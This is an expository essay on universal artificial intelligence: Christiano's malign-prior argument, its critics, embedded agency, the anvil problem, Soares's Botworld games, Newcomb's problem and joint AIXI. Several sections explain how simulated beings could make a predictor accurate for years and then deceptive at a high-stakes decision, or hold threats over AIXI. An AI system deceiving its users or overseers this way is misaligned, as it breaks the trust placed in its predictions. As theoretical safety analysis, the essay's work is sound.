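Suppose we attach a camera to an AI, condition M on the bits that the camera records, and use the resulting predictions to make decisions with large economic stakes. This is Christiano's own example. The straightforward program for these bits simulates our universe and prints what the camera records. The laws of physics may be short, but the program must also pick out one camera on one planet and specify how it turns light into bits. Physics does not mark this spot as special, so the program needs many more bits to find it. Christiano thinks these extra bits leave room for a less direct program. His argument has four steps:

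1. Short programs can contain whole universes.
2. Intelligent beings may evolve in some of these universes.
3. Some of these beings may want to influence people who predict with the universal distribution, and may find a way to do it.
4. The programs that contain such beings may outweigh the straightforward program.

M weights programs by length alone, no matter how many steps they run, so short programs can contain universes. The claim that intelligent beings evolve in them also assumes that simple laws and a simple starting state are often enough to produce such beings. If they are, the program does not have to describe the beings, because they arise when it runs.

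Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, roughly estimates the length of a program for a universe with intelligent life. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. The rules take as little as 6 bytes in a very compact programming language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square and 2 more for an instruction to print the state of one cell at regular intervals, for a total of 16 bytes. He gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range for such a program. Only the figure for the rules is solid. Nobody knows whether a pattern that small could ever lead to intelligent life, and Xu says he is no expert.

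The third step requires several premises. The beings must work out that their physics is simple, so that a short program computes their universe. They must care about what happens in other universes, and be able to guess where someone is using the universal distribution to decide something important. They must also control whatever part of their world the program prints. In the comments on Michael Cohen's *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021), Christiano retold this step as a story about our own descendants. After a very long time, they discover that a Turing machine with 22 states computes their universe, and they take this as a hint that they may exist inside somebody's prediction. They devote a tiny fraction of their resources to the possibility. If they decide to act on it with a probability of only 1 per cent, the case in which they do keeps 1/100 of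 the program's weight, which is equivalent to making the program about 7 bits longer.

For the programs to outweigh the straightforward one, specifying the beings' universe, their choice to interfere and the instruction that reads their output must together take fewer bits than the straightforward program does. Christiano thinks this is possible because of what he calls the anthropic update. The beings only try to predict data that someone will feed into M before an important decision, and only where that person's reference machine gives the beings' own universe a short description. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough. By ignoring all other cases, the beings can give the remaining ones between a billion and a trillion times as much weight, which is equivalent to saving 30 to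 40 bits. The straightforward program doesn't get this saving, because it has to pick out the camera from all the other places in the universe, most of which involve no decision.

The shortest program for our camera could work by simulating someone else's universe. Xu compares this to a version of the programming language Python in which the programmer must type every character ten times, except inside quoted text. Python's exec command runs quoted text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost anything in the new language is to type exec with each letter repeated ten times and put an ordinary Python program in the quotation marks. Any safety feature that the new language had and Python lacked would then be useless.

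Xu also argues that a program that predicts correctly for years and then misleads us need not be longer than one that just keeps predicting correctly. An instruction to switch would add length, but the program doesn't need one, since the beings inside it decide to switch for reasons of their own.

### Thirty-two to one

Suppose the straightforward program has 105 bits and a misleading program has 100. Real programs would be much longer, but the ratio of their weights depends only on the difference in length. The weights are 2^−105 and 2^−100, so the misleading program has 2^5 = 32 times the weight. As long as both programs print what the camera records, conditioning on the data removes neither of them, and the ratio stays at 32 to 1 however many correct predictions they make. If we ignore all other programs, then when the two first disagree, M gives the false prediction a probability of 32/33,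 or about 97 per cent.

The next bit rules out the misleading program, leaving all the weight with the straightforward one. M has made one bad error, and the error bound from the previous section limits how often this can happen. M gives the true sequence a probability of at least 2^−105, and each error of this size multiplies that probability by at most 1/33, so there can be at most 20 such errors in the infinite future, however many misleading programs there are. Someone who only compares the forecasts with the data would not consider this a bad record.

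Beings planning a deception would choose when to make each error. Readers argued about this in the comments on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). One defended a computable version of Solomonoff induction, which runs only programs below a fixed length and running time, by pointing out that it has the same kind of error bound. Another replied that a program with its own goals also predicts very well on average, and can stay within the bound while saving its few false predictions for when they are useful. The reply is mathematically correct, because the bound limits total error regardless of what depends on each prediction.

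A single error may be enough to lose an agent all future reward. Suppose AIXI can press a button. Under the straightforward program, pressing it ends all reward. Under the misleading program, pressing it gives a reward of 1 at every step afterwards. Both programs give 1/2 at each step if the button is left alone. Pressing then has an expected value of 32/33, so AIXI presses. If the straightforward program is right, AIXI learns this from the next percept but never receives any reward again. One commenter on Wyeth's post raised a similar case, in which a deceived agent might hand over all its power in return for a promised reward and be unable to take it back when the reward failed to arrive.

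A threat can work even better than a promise. Suppose that pressing the button would really give a reward of 1 at every step, but the misleading program gives no further reward once the button is pressed. Pressing is then worth only 1/33, so AIXI doesn't press the button. The two programs give the same percepts until the button is pressed, so AIXI never observes anything that distinguishes them, and the ratio stays at 32 to 1. AIXI predicts everything it observes correctly, yet it gets half the reward it could have had. Wyeth notes in a comment that a threat can stay credible longer than a promise because the agent may never do the thing that would test it.

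Wyeth now reads the malign prior argument in a similar way, as a needlessly complicated example of the simpler fact that a bad prior can stop an agent from exploring. The button example supports his reading, because the calculation is the same whether scheming beings are behind the threat or the reference machine just happens to make that program short. Leike and Hutter have also built reference machines that misdirect AIXI without any such beings. However, that simpler fact doesn't establish that an ordinary reference machine gives a bad prior, which is what Christiano tries to show.

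### What the beings could know

Cohen doubts that the beings could control what their program prints. In his version, they live on the work tapes of a Turing machine. The machine never reads its output tape, so what it writes there has no effect on the work tapes, and the beings can never observe it. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally likely machine writes a 0. The machine in Cohen's example has ten internal states and reads three binary tapes, which makes 80 situations. In each one it may write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing. Even if the beings understood their own physics perfectly, they would face 3^80 (about 10^38) equally likely output rules, and no amount of intelligence would help them choose between those rules.

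Cohen adds that if the beings suspect someone is running their world for its predictions, they should infer that its output has been accurate so far. They should then carry on as before, since a false prediction would end the simulation. He concludes that only beings with unfounded but correct superstitions about the output tape would behave as Christiano describes, and that a program would need extra bits to produce them.

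Christiano replied that the straightforward program has the same difficulty. None of those simple output rules reads the bits from a camera on Earth either, so the program needs much extra machinery to find them. The comparison depends on how many of the possible rules pick out such a camera and how many pick out something that a determined civilisation can control. The beings could arrange matter in clumps the size of stars, stage the highest-energy events in their universe, or build a quadrillion cameras. They could try many of these at once and ignore every rule they have no hope of influencing. Christiano concedes that a camera on Earth has an advantage because it comes earlier in history, when a program has fewer other interesting things to read from, but he thinks this advantage is small.

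This seems a good answer to the claim that the beings' task is impossible. Cohen shows that they cannot know which rule is in force, but they don't need to know if they can cover more of the rules than an ordinary camera does by accident. However, nobody has counted how many rules the beings or the camera would cover, and Christiano calls his conclusion tentative.

Cohen also asked why the anthropic update should need living beings. A program could sample directly from the universal distribution, restricted to data that matter to decision-makers, and would have no motive to deceive anyone. Christiano answered that describing the universal distribution inside itself usually takes many more bits than describing a universe where reasoners evolve. Cohen thinks the reasoners would face the same overhead, because they too have to simulate one kind of machine on another. He accepts that intuitions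 about this can reasonably differ.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, raised a problem about computability. The beings live inside a program, so they can only do what a program can do. M is uncomputable, so they can neither calculate it nor simulate anyone who uses it. In nostalgebraist's view, they can influence M, but they cannot work out which influence they want. At best they can study people who use a computable approximation. But anyone who needs answers in a reasonable time will choose an approximation that favours fast programs, and a program that has to run a whole universe before it makes a useful prediction is very slow. The post concludes that the beings can understand such an approximation but have no influence on it.

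Timing is also a problem. If the beings simulate a predictor that in turn runs their universe, the inner copy always lags behind the original. By the time the copy reaches the moment when the program prints something, that moment may be far in the beings' past, where they can no longer change it.

One commenter thought that rough knowledge would be enough. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and can exploit this without simulating the government and the other nine experts. On this view, we can assume that the beings approximate M well and treat the remaining error as a detail. In reply, nostalgebraist pointed out that small departures from an ideal sometimes change the result completely. The layer of air next to an aeroplane's wing is very thin, but a calculation that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing wrong. The expert example shows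 that manipulation is possible without a full simulation, so the argument doesn't flatly contradict itself, but it doesn't show that rough guesses would save the 30 or 40 bits in Xu's estimate. That estimate assumes that the beings can tell quite precisely whom to target.

### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth at first rejected the malign prior argument. In his reply to a long list of criticisms of AIXI, he complained that people kept making claims about the universal distribution without proof, and he begged them to prove theorems. He named the universe in which someone uses M Predictoria, and the one whose inhabitants want to interfere Adversaria. M gives weight to Adversaria only as an explanation of the data that people in Predictoria observe, so Adversaria matters only if Predictoria might be a simulation inside it. Wyeth thought this possibility lengthened the explanation without explaining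 anything new. He also expected different simulators to intervene at different times and in different directions, so that nobody could predict much from their interventions.

Xu had already considered whether rival influences might cancel out. A program's weight falls so quickly with its length that a single universe might have most of the influence over any one decision. If a hundred universes had equal weight, each could interfere with a probability of 1 per cent and would get a hundredth of the benefit on average.

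Wei Dai, another contributor to these debates, responded to Wyeth by counting simulations. Suppose Predictoria and Adversaria have the same laws of physics but different starting states. The lengths of the two shortest programs are then roughly

real Predictoria: K(laws) + K(Predictoria's start | laws) + K(location of the planet)

one simulation: K(laws) + K(Adversaria's start | laws) + K(location of the simulation),

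where K(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that prints a when given b. Adversaria's civilisation and its technology add nothing to the length, because they develop from the starting state. Dai imagines a trillion full-size physical copies of Predictoria, with hidden nanobots that can alter important events. If each copy takes about as many bits to locate as the original planet, each has about the same weight as the original, and together they have a trillion times as much.

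The argument depends on how many bits it takes to specify each copy's location. A trillion is about 2^40, so if it takes 40 extra bits to pick out one copy among the trillion, all the copies together get only as much weight as the original. In a later comment, Wyeth denied that running a trillion simulations would give Adversaria a trillion times the weight it would get from running one. Dai acknowledges that his argument also requires civilisations like Adversaria to be common among those that reach Predictoria's stage.

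The two also disagree about what happens as time passes without interference. Wyeth argues that a program must specify when the simulators interfere, and that only a few moments have short descriptions. Such moments become rarer over time, so Predictoria should eventually learn that it is not in such a simulation. He admits that this could take many years, and that the fear might persist around important decisions. Dai replies that the simulators could stop each simulation soon after they interfere and start a new one from the latest state of the real Predictoria, so the simulations would never lose their share of the weight.

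A different consideration, which came out of conversations at an agent foundations conference, changed Wyeth's mind. We know that anything that makes predictions about our universe is also part of it, but M does not use this fact. Under M, the data might come from the inside of a star or from a cloud of dust, so the straightforward program needs extra bits to place its sensors in a robot or a brain. Adversaria's inhabitants only simulate decision-makers, so their program gets most of that information without extra bits. The question is then whether Adversaria's laws take more bits than the straightforward program uses to locate the predictor. Wyeth is not sure, but he thinks that locating the predictor can't take many more bits than Adversaria's laws do. Intelligent life spreads through all of Adversaria, so given its laws, describing intelligence takes few extra bits, and that description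 makes the predictor easy to find. Any advantage for Adversaria would therefore be small.

He still lists many obstacles. Adversaria must be simple, and intelligent life has to appear there fairly early, because a very late time may take too many bits to specify. The inhabitants must have a great deal of computing power and care very much about other universes. They may also have to coordinate with rivals whom they cannot easily predict. People in Predictoria must be able to reason about Adversaria. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but that the universal distribution probably isn't malign in practice.

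Vanessa Kosoy, in a review posted under Xu's article, also traces the problem to the gap between the predictor and its world, and she is more worried than Wyeth. A dualistic agent's hypotheses are about its own percepts, so each needs a bridge rule that specifies how the state of the world determines what this particular agent perceives. Kosoy illustrates this with a highly intelligent being that wizards summon to save their world. It soon understands the world's laws, but they don't explain why it is itself and not a milkmaid in a nearby village. The hypothesis that someone is simulating its point of view does explain this. Kosoy thinks any sufficiently powerful dualistic agent that prefers simple explanations could reach the same conclusion, even if it has never used Solomonoff's formula. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*,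 likewise holds that Solomonoff induction contributes little to the argument and that a more general argument can replace it.

### Finding out what M predicts

If Christiano is right, then at some critical moment M gives a high probability to a false prediction, and AIXI acts on it. Someone who had a complete list of M's probabilities could work out what AIXI will do without knowing about the simulated beings. The calculation for the button used only the lengths of two programs and the percepts they print. If another 100-bit program printed the same percepts without simulating anyone, AIXI would press the same button.

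Without the beings, it would look like an extraordinary coincidence for so short a program to predict correctly for years and then go wrong exactly when it can do the most harm. Writing out such a sequence directly would take many bits. Christiano argues that a short program might print it anyway, because running the program produces someone who wants that result. This would be very hard to guess from the formula for M.

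Similarly, a chess player who cannot search Shannon's whole tree of moves has to think about pinned knights and weak pawns. These considerations help the player estimate which move a full search would select, but the result of the full search would take precedence if the two differed.

The reasons behind M's probabilities also matter to anyone who wants to change those probabilities. Xu considers choosing the reference machine using very precise historical data, so that no distant civilisation would have the resources to work out which machine we use. He also considers penalising programs that take a long time to run. Nobody would think of choosing the machine that way unless they already suspected that the programs might contain intelligent beings. However, both remedies change the programs' weights and so produce a different distribution.

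An agent with a malign prior could not use this suspicion so easily. As one commenter on Wyeth's post explained, its model of the world might begin to predict that most of its available actions will end in disaster, without the agent recognising the beings as intruders. The agent cannot set aside its beliefs because it suspects the beings have manipulated them, since that suspicion would itself be one of its beliefs. Christiano, Cohen and Wyeth all assume that the probabilities determine what such an agent will do. They disagree about what the probabilities are, which depends on the lengths of programs that nobody has written.

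## The view that the agent's own program matters

Christiano, Cohen and Wyeth disagree about what AIXI would predict, but all three treat the agent only as a rule that turns histories into actions. An agent in the real world would be a machine that runs on a chip an accident could crush, gives off heat as it calculates, and contains a program somebody else might read. Two machines could follow the same rule and still differ in all of these respects. If these differences change what happens to the machines, even a complete account of their predictions and plans leaves out something that affects how well they do.

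### Inside and outside the world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use two characters to explain the problem. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy is playing real life. Her world contains her, so she is smaller than it and cannot store an exact model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so she can change herself and other things can change her. Whatever she decides to do is also a fact about the world.

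AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant say the theory makes them feel they understand how Alexei works, and they want to understand Emmy equally well. An embedded agent like Emmy has no clear input and output channels, and its reasoning about the world includes reasoning about itself.

Self-knowledge causes problems even in easy decisions. Suppose Emmy can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and only wants money. If she knows for certain that she will take the $5, the probability that she takes the $10 is zero. To calculate the expected value of taking the $10, a Bayesian has to divide by that probability, so the value is undefined.

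The problem gets worse for an agent that uses logic. One such agent searches for a proof of the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 if it doesn't. If it finds a proof, the sentence is true, because the agent takes the $5 and logic counts an "if" statement as true when its first half is false. Löb's theorem states that if we can prove that a proof of some sentence would make the sentence true, we can prove the sentence. The proof therefore exists, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a slightly different agent, which considers any proof about what taking each bill leads to and tries short proofs first, takes the $10.

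AIXI avoids this because it assigns no probability to its own actions, but it can do so only by leaving itself out of the world it models.

### The anvil problem

When AIXI calculates the value of a plan, it assumes that it will still choose the best action at every later step. As *The Problem with AIXI* points out, its computation also lies outside every environment it considers. A robot running an approximation of AIXI may see its own computer through a camera and learn a lot about what falling anvils do to computers. But none of the environments in ξ has that computer choosing AIXI's actions. Critics therefore worry that the robot might drop an anvil on the computer to see what happens, or take it apart for spare parts.

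AIXI can still expect an anvil to be bad for it. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose reading the missing probability in a semimeasure as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. In the three-program example, the missing 1/8 already contributed zero reward. Martin and colleagues prove that counting the missing probability this way gives every plan the value it would have if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no outcome is worse than death. If all rewards are negative, death is the best outcome, and an agent that knows its environment will choose certain death whenever it can. Subtracting the same amount from every reward can therefore change the agent's behaviour, though it doesn't in most reinforcement learning.

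Experience lowers AIXI's estimate of its risk of death, however. Suppose the true environment ends with a probability of 1/10 at each step. A second environment gives the same percepts in the same proportions but never ends, so each percept the agent survives to see is 10/9 times as likely there. After 100 steps, the odds have shifted towards the second environment by a factor of about 38,000. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk, along the path it follows, goes to zero whatever the true risk is. It may still give a high probability of death to actions it never takes. AIXI could therefore keep avoiding anvils if it starts out predicting that they would kill it, but it won't learn that prediction by surviving.

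One AIXI specialist replied anonymously that this is true of any learner. A person who has never seen anything crushed may not know to avoid an anvil either, and learning this doesn't require knowing how one's own brain works. Hutter has made a similar point in conversation with Wyeth, saying that people believed for thousands of years that their minds were separate from their bodies, and mostly got along fine. But most people also feel pain, and people who feel none often injure themselves badly. Wyeth accepts that engineers could give a robot something like pain by lowering its reward when its sensors detect damage. The robot could learn to avoid the signal long before it knew what the signal meant.

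Wyeth also has a more formal answer. He and Hutter found that they had been making different assumptions about how AIXI behaves after actions it would not have chosen. Suppose engineers attach an electrode to the robot's chip, and the arm swings right although AIXI's rule selects left. The usual version of AIXI takes the record of its actions as given, so it learns what happens when the arm swings right, but nothing about the electrode. Wyeth's "off-policy" version ignores the record. It uses its percepts to recalculate what it would have chosen, gets "left", and sees on camera that the arm went right. The environment programs then have to explain the difference, and the short ones will do so with laws about chips and electrodes. Those laws also imply that an anvil would permanently interfere with the arm.

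Let f be the rule by which tampering turns the action that the agent chose into the action that happens, and let μ_f be the environment μ with this rule built in. Wyeth proves that

V(off-policy agent with its actions altered by f, in μ) = V(AIXI, in μ_f).

The off-policy agent therefore does as well under tampering as AIXI would in a game whose rules included the tampering. If f is computable, μ_f is already one of the environments in ξ.

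The last step, from electrodes to anvils, is informal, and it requires engineers to tamper gently with the chip before the robot can do anything drastic. Wyeth doesn't claim to have solved every problem of this kind. For example, an approximation that receives more computing power might look back at its earlier, worse choices, treat them as the result of tampering, and conclude that more computing power prevents tampering. He has not been able to prove whether it would.

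### Existential despair

Christiano thinks that self-destruction is a mild failure compared with what is likely to happen. In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, he imagines an approximation of AIXI in an indestructible box, connected to the outside by an input wire and an output wire. The agent has worked out the laws of physics. Two kinds of program now predict its percepts perfectly:

- In the control model, the agent's actions determine the signal on the output wire, and physics determines everything else.
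- In the bystander model, physics determines everything, including the signal on the output wire, and the program ignores the actions it receives.

The two models make the same predictions as long as the computer works, because physics makes the computer send out the actions that the agent chooses. Christiano estimates that the control model needs about 10,000 more bits than the bystander model to specify where the agent's actions override physics. On that estimate, the bystander model has about 2^10,000 times as much weight.

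In the bystander model, every action leads to the same reward, so the model has no effect on the agent's choice. The choice depends on the other programs, and Christiano points out that many of these are longer than the bystander model but shorter than the control model. One of them ignores the agent's actions unless the agent sends the sequence 0011011000111010100, and then gives it a large reward. If this program is 100 bits longer than the bystander model, it still has 2^9,900 times the weight of the control model. The agent would send the sequence, receive nothing, and go on to test another program of the same kind, so its behaviour would be completely erratic.

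Wyeth replies that AIXI doesn't work like this, because its environment programs receive the actions as input. If the robot's arm does what AIXI chose, a program can copy the action from its input and doesn't have to generate it. A commenter on Christiano's post gave the example of a relay station that sends the agent's own signals back to it. A program that repeats its input is very short, while one that ignores the input has to generate a complicated series of signals itself.

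This works for the relay station, but it is less convincing for a whole universe. The bystander model doesn't have to spell out the agent's actions either, because they follow from laws it already contains, and the universal distribution doesn't penalise computation time. The control model receives the actions as input but still has to specify where they enter the world. AIXI itself is protected because it is uncomputable, so no program can simulate its choices in general. A physical approximation lacks this protection because it is computable.

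Christiano considers another way the approximation might avoid this problem. It can easily check that the control model gives the right signal on the output wire, since that signal is its own action. To check the bystander model, it would have to simulate its own computer, which it rarely has the computing power to do. The bystander model therefore leaves more of the data unverified, and the agent might trust it less. But the control model loses most of this advantage if the agent can observe even one hardware component that helps to produce the signal. Christiano also thinks an AI's good behaviour is fragile if it depends on the AI failing to notice something.

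Others expect the strange programs to cancel out, since for each one that rewards a sequence there should be an equally short one that punishes it. However, programs with equal weights don't cancel if the possible gain and loss differ. If the agent normally gets a reward of 0.3 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, it can gain up to 0.7 by sending the sequence but lose at most 0.3. Christiano considers it extremely unlikely that all such effects would add up to normal behaviour.

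### A robot whose code others can read

Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, designed a game in which the agent's code affects its reward directly. It takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid where the robots' programs are part of the world. A robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1, and another called Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega will swap only if Rob commits to the trade first. Rob's program may be too large for Omega to simulate, so Omega reads the first eight registers of Rob's memory, which must contain a simple program that drops the cargo on the next turn and does nothing else.

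Suppose Rob runs AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that only considers programs up to a fixed length and running time. Rob plays the game over and over, so there is plenty of time to learn. AIXItl may come to predict Omega perfectly, but it can only write to its output register, so none of its actions will put the right program in the other registers. A short fixed program written for this game wins the $100 cargo every time.

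We could connect AIXItl's output to the whole of Rob's memory. Soares replies that the machine might stop being AIXItl after its first action, in which case the theorems about AIXItl would no longer apply to it. One commenter suggested saving a backup, running whatever program AIXItl writes, and then reloading the backup. This would let AIXItl rewrite Rob's code without ceasing to exist, though the commenter admitted that AIXItl could not control the backup.

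Wyeth doubts that such cases matter much. No program computes AIXI, so it has no code to read. People would also do badly in this game. If a doctor would treat us only when a brain scan showed a particular pattern, most of us could not produce it. At best, we could try to think about certain things. Wyeth suggests letting an approximation of AIXI do the same by choosing some of its own computations, much as it chooses its other actions.

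Nobody has to read code in Soares's other example. Rob can cooperate or exploit, but he can only work out how to exploit by doing a very long calculation. Omega can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each. If Rob exploits a cooperative Omega, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets 0. If Omega defects, both get 1. Omega can measure Rob's temperature and defects whenever Rob heats up.

AIXItl runs through a vast number of programs at every step, so it heats up and gets 1 point, even if it always cooperates. A program that consists of the single instruction "cooperate" would then take the same actions in every situation, but it stays cool and gets 2 points. Legg cared only about how well an agent performs, but in this game, performance also depends on how the agent calculates its actions.

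A commenter suggested that Rob could run hot all the time, so that his temperature would reveal nothing. That might persuade some opponents to stop measuring it, but not one that has already committed to defecting whenever Rob is hot.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor, again usually called Omega, offers you two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other is closed, and it contains $1,000,000 that Omega put there if Omega predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. You may take only the closed box or both boxes.

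Suppose Omega predicts correctly 99 per cent of the time. People who take one box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about what is in the box, so it recommends taking one. Causal decision theory counts only what your choice can cause. Taking both gets you $1,000 more whether or not the money is already in the box, so it recommends taking both. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, recommends taking one box because your decision and Omega's prediction both depend on how you reason.

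*On Functional Decision Theory* considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. It argues that taking both is rational because you can see that you will get $1,000 more, even though almost everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million and most of those who take both leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares think a way of choosing should be judged by how well it works out for the agent, and by that standard taking one box is rational.

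People usually describe AIXI as a causal decision theorist, but this is less clear in the closed-box version of Newcomb's problem, where AIXI learns what was in the box only after it acts. A short environment program can give $1,000,000 after one action and $1,000 after the other, without representing when Omega filled the box. If the game is repeated and AIXI has tried both actions, this program will predict well and AIXI will take one box. The transparent version is different because AIXI sees the money before it acts, and no program in ξ may let a percept depend on a later action. If AIXI plays only once and sees two full boxes, it has every reason to take both. An accurate Omega would have predicted this and left the large box empty.

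Wyeth says he would take one box himself, but for causal reasons. The obvious way for Omega to predict him is to simulate him, so he gives himself a 50 per cent chance of being the simulation. Taking one box causes Omega to put in the $1,000,000 if he is the simulation and costs him $1,000 if he isn't, so it is better by $499,500 on average. It isn't obvious that AIXI could reason this way, because it only values rewards in its own percepts. If its percepts end when the simulation does, it gains nothing from money that goes to somebody else.

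### An agent made of bits

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-time embedded intelligence*, proposed what they call the first formal measure of intelligence for agents that are completely part of their environment. They first let the agent and the environment share storage, so the environment can change the agent. They then let the environment do all of the agent's computing as well, which leaves only the environment's machine where Hutter had pictured two machines connected by their tapes. Wyeth explains in *What makes a theory of intelligence useful* that, in the most extreme version, the agent is a collection of bits on that machine's tape, and the goal is to find which bits would earn the most reward over the agent's lifetime.

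This covers all the earlier cases, since an anvil overwrites the bits and Omega reads them. The new measure also combines Legg's measure of intelligence with Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, the search for the best program to run on a particular computer.

Wyeth objects that this assumes too little to be a theory of intelligence. If the agent can be any string of bits, the question becomes what is best to build, and the answer might not be intelligent. It might be a boat if a flood is coming, or nothing at all if we average over all possible universes. The answer also depends heavily on the environment's machine, since the best pattern for the Game of Life would probably look nothing like the best program for a laptop. Solomonoff's predictor can recover from an awkward reference machine as it sees more data, but a program that won't run on the environment's machine can't learn anything.

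This is a good reason not to expect a general formula like AIXI's for the best bits. But it doesn't show that the description is wrong, and a real robot's program is a pattern in its memory.

Benja Fallenstein and Soares found a different problem, announced in *New paper* (2014) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research organisation. They studied an agent that can modify itself and treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In one model based on logic, a naive version of this agent can put off an important task forever, because each version reasons that a later one will do it. If we forbid this kind of trust, Löb's theorem prevents the agent from accepting the conclusions of a successor that reasons as well as it does.

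### Actions, policies and programs

In *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, Wyeth argues that these debates mix up three questions: which action is best, which policy is best, and which agent is best to build. Action theory treats the decision-maker as separate from the world. Wyeth originally called it "decision theory", but people already use that name for all three. In policy theory, the world's response can depend on the agent's policy. Agent theory is about which physical thing we should build, so it has to consider the agent's program, its hardware and the resources needed to run it.

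We can express the difference in terms of what the next percept e may depend on. As before, h is the history and a is the latest action. Let π be the agent's policy and p the program that computes it.

| Theory | Probability of the next percept | Do two programs with the same policy always do equally well? |
|---|---|---|
| Action theory | μ(e given h, a) | Yes |
| Policy theory | μ(e given h, a, π) | Yes |
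| Agent theory | μ(e given h, a, p) | No |

Wyeth thinks AIXI is arguably a general solution to the first problem and knows of none for the other two. AIXI's expectimax tree works only in the first row, because it compares actions while holding the environment fixed. In the second row, changing the policy can change the environment, so we have to compare whole policies. The policy still determines how well the agent does, though, and only the third row is a problem for someone who wants to describe an agent by its policy.

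Newcomb's problem usually belongs in the second row. Omega cares whether you take one box or two, not which language your program is written in. If Omega predicts by simulation, two programs with the same policy get the same money. If it instead predicts from some pattern in your neurons, the problem moves to the third row. Wyeth thinks we then cannot say what to do without knowing which patterns Omega rewards.

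Existential despair belongs in the first row. The world outside the box responds only to the signals on the output wire, so any program that sends the same signals has the same effect. The control and bystander models differ on what would happen if the agent acted differently, which is what ξ specifies. Christiano's argument is about which beliefs a physical approximation would have. If he is right, a description of the agent by its predictions and plans would include the erratic behaviour.

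The anvil is mostly a first-row case too, because it crushes the chip whatever program is running, and a crushed chip runs no program. The electrode also belongs in the first row, because it changes an action the agent has already chosen. Wyeth's off-policy version differs from the usual AIXI only in what it does after certain histories, so it is a different policy. Partial damage is harder to deal with. If a stray particle flips one bit in the robot's memory, the effect depends on what the program used that bit for. One program may carry on as before, while another that had the same policy until then starts dropping anvils. We can still write a rule f that describes the damage for any given program, but the rule will be different for each program.

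Soares's games are in the third row from the start. Omega pays for the contents of eight registers or for a low temperature, and two programs that take the same actions can differ in both. Letting the agent choose its own computations, as Wyeth suggests, makes some of these differences part of the policy. But running the program that makes that choice also uses registers and produces heat.

Wyeth thinks cases like these are rare, and that we should handle them as engineering problems, with good security and cryptography. An agent that could be exploited through its code might keep the code secret, or build a successor that is harder to exploit. He recommends starting from action theory and correcting it where its assumptions fail. This may be sensible advice for building an agent, but the corrections would have to include facts about the agent's program that its policy does not contain.

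## The view that the distribution should also cover the agent's own actions

Some of these corrections may not need the agent's program. AIXI assigns no probabilities to its own actions, so it can't predict that damage to its hardware will make it misbehave. If the distribution also covered its actions, the agent could learn about itself the same way it learns about everything else. We could still describe it by its predictions and plans, but some of the predictions would be about its own actions.

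### One sequence for actions and percepts

The most direct way to make this change is to run ordinary Solomonoff induction on the whole history. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Its beliefs are the universal distribution M over the sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂…, so every hypothesis ν must predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. After a history h and an action a, the probability of the percept e is M(hae) / M(ha). Joint AIXI plans with these probabilities the same way AIXI plans with ξ.

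The action now affects the weights. Once the agent takes action a, the weight of ν becomes

w(ν) · ν(ha) / M(ha),

so a hypothesis that predicted this action gains weight before the next percept arrives. AIXI changes the weights of its environments only when it receives a percept.

Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under the first, the agent takes L with probability 9/10, and every reward is 1. Under the second, it takes L with probability 1/10, and every reward is 0. This might happen if designers who give high rewards also tend to build agents that take L. The action doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis, so AIXI expects a reward of 1/2 whatever it does. For joint AIXI, taking L raises the weight of the first hypothesis to 9/10, while taking R lowers it to 1/10, so it takes L. This is evidential decision theory, which also favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

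We get AIXI's beliefs if we rule out connections between the agent's policy and its environment. Suppose every hypothesis pairs a policy with an environment, and its weight is the policy's weight times the environment's. An action is then evidence about the policy but not about the environment. Wyeth and Hutter show that the resulting distribution over percepts matches ξ up to a constant factor. Joint AIXI differs because M also includes hypotheses in which the agent and its environment have something in common.

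### The copying environment

AIXI's error bounds hold for any sequence of actions, because its hypotheses don't have to predict the actions. Joint AIXI's hypotheses must also predict its actions, which come from a planning rule that is probably harder to compute than any of the hypotheses. In that case the learning problem is not realisable, because the process that produces the history is not among the hypotheses. Earlier writers mostly assumed, without proof, that such an agent would fail to learn. Wyeth and Hutter test this assumption by considering the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

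Their test environment has two actions, 0 and 1, and gives the agent a reward equal to its action. AIXI's ξ gives this environment a positive weight, so its total error is bounded whatever the agent does. But a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane implies that for some sequence of actions, the probability that M gives to the correct reward falls short of 1 by more than a fixed amount infinitely often. So the probability that M gives to the whole series of correct rewards goes to zero, whereas under ξ it stays above a fixed positive number.

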